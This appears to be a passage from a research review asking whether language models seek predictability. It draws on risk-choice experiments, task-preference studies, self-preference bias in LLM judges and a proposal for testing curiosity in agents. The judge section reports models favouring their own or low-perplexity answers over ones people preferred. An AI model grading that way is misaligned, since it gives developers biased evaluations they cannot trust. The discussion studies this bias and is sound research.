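The models in the planet game behaved most like the first agent. The last agent has no interest in predictability, but its choices look the same as those of an agent that prefers predictable payoffs. Subtracting 5 coins from every payoff distinguishes the two agents. The certain button then always pays zero, so the last agent, which leaves whenever it fails to win, spends only a third of its time there, while the agent that prefers predictable payoffs stays.

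*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks of this type. In both, one option always paid zero and the other was risky. The risky option's rare outcome was a large loss in one task and a large gain in the other, and the averages differed slightly.

| Risky option | Average payoff | Risky choices by models | Risky choices by people |
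|---|---|---|---|
| +1 with 90% probability, otherwise −10 | −0.1 | 74–90% | 71% |
| −1 with 90% probability, otherwise +10 | +0.1 | 14–49% | 28% |

In both tasks, the models mostly chose whichever option usually paid more, even though this lowered their average payoff. If they had a general preference for certainty, they would have chosen the sure zero both times. Across four tasks, 78 to 91 percent of their choices matched the rule of picking the option that had done better in the previous round. People also reacted to surprise itself, becoming more likely to change their choice after a rare event, even when the event had favoured the option they had just chosen. The models didn't show this effect.

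The players saw the payoffs of both options after every round, so choosing the sure zero didn't make the next message any easier to predict. The experiment tests for a preference for safe payoffs, which is related to seeking predictability but different from it.

Models can also choose well in such tasks. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people, 120 in each of three tasks. In a card game with four decks, all five models did better than people, and four scored close to standard exploration strategies. So language models don't always explore poorly. These results don't contradict those from the planet game, because a player can score well by quickly finding a good option and staying with it.

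Two of the decks had equally good average returns. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the one with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. People used both about equally.

Which of the two decks is more predictable depends on the measure. Suppose, for example, that one deck costs 50 coins half the time and the other costs 250 coins one time in ten, so that both cost 25 on average. The first has the smaller spread, with a standard deviation of 25 coins against 75. The second has the lower entropy, 0.33 nats against 0.69, because it usually costs nothing. An agent that avoids large losses would choose the first deck, and one that avoids surprisal would choose the second. The five models differed in their choices, so they had no shared preference for either kind of predictability.

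### Tedious tasks and familiar subjects

Choices between kinds of work give mixed results. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose. Some pairs offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job. For outputs of the same length, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference grew with the models' capability. A list of temperature conversions is highly predictable, so a model drawn to predictable output should have chosen the longer list more often.

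Another result suggests that models prefer the familiar. The researchers let models write about anything they liked, then created questions that would lead to essays like these. Nearly every model preferred these questions to real ones from Quora. The free essays were also very alike. A language model sorted them by tone and labelled 336 of 400 as contemplative.

The researchers didn't measure surprisal, so the models may have preferred those questions for their subject rather than because the answers were easy to write. The models were also choosing what to write, not what they would learn from their surroundings. When given free time and tools, the more capable models did more and covered more topics in a session, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for the predictable that grows with capability.

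### Judges that prefer easy text

The closest evidence to a measured preference for predictability comes from models that grade text. Developers often have a language model compare two answers, and many of these judges favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight models with human raters on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred another model's.

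To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues looked at the perplexity of the answers under each judge. Four of the six open models they examined favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. Several later Llama models also had this stronger preference for low-perplexity answers. The researchers conclude that judges favour their own text because it is familiar. They couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, so this explanation is untested for the model with the largest bias.

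The comparison with people helps because the usual measures of self-preference can fail to separate it from a real difference in quality. To avoid this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing a judge's scores with separate reference judgments.

Later checks suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' answers at similar perplexity. Among the answers they found easiest to predict, judges still favoured their own on programming problems by a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias. On health questions the ratio was only 1.03. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied comparisons between answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between relative perplexity and a judge's preference, which would mean that perplexity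 accounts for only 9 to 16 percent of the variation.

The bias also depends on the task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five frontier models predicted how much their own and other models' ideas would improve results on eight small machine-learning problems. They were no more optimistic about their own ideas. Predicting such gains is closer to what a research agent does when it decides what to try next.

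When a language model judges two answers and prefers the one it finds easier to predict, it isn't seeking predictability, because both answers already exist and its verdict doesn't affect what it reads next. An agent that chose among its own draft plans this way might keep picking familiar ones, which would narrow its output but wouldn't necessarily make the results of those plans predictable.

### Varied sampling and curiosity

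*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* argues that if agents explore too little, sampling more varied actions only makes their exploration more random. An agent investigating a new material could generate many different hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would instead predict what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, then run the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses.

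The paper sets four requirements for a curious agent. The agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions, and keep what it has learned after the text leaves its context. For open-ended work, it must also choose for itself what to investigate.

The emphasis on improvement comes from an old problem in reinforcement learning. An agent rewarded for surprise may watch television static forever, because it can never learn to predict the static. Suppose an agent can watch a clock, roll a die or try an unfamiliar tool. The clock's next reading has an entropy of zero. A die roll has 1.79 nats, however many times the agent has rolled it. The tool has four equally likely behaviours at first, or 1.39 nats, but after a few tries the agent can predict it almost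 perfectly. An agent that seeks predictability watches the clock, one that seeks surprise rolls the die, and a curious one, which seeks to improve its predictions, tries the tool.

One objection is that language models already learn from their context, since each observation can improve an agent's later predictions without changing its weights. The paper accepts that this may meet the first two requirements, but says that the agent still doesn't choose its actions to learn from them, and that it loses the improvement when the context is full. The requirement that the agent retain what it learns is partly a matter of definition. An agent that always ran the most informative experiment but kept the results only in its context would explore well, yet not count as curious under this requirement.

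Current technology can meet the other requirements. The paper cites WorldLLM, a system that keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them after each observation and chooses actions using its prediction errors. People still define the range of hypotheses it can consider.

The paper proposes testing whether an agent acts in order to learn by offering it actions of similar value for the task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and it should lose that preference when an experimenter switches off the signal that rewards learning. If an agent consistently preferred the *less* informative action, that would, other things being equal, be evidence of predictability seeking.

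In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), agents toured four rooms and could then move freely among them, reading letters sorted by theme. One room held coding problems and another held repetitive tasks. To test whether agents prefer predictable material, an experimenter could adapt this design by filling two rooms with equally useful letters, making one set much easier to predict, and swapping the sets halfway through.
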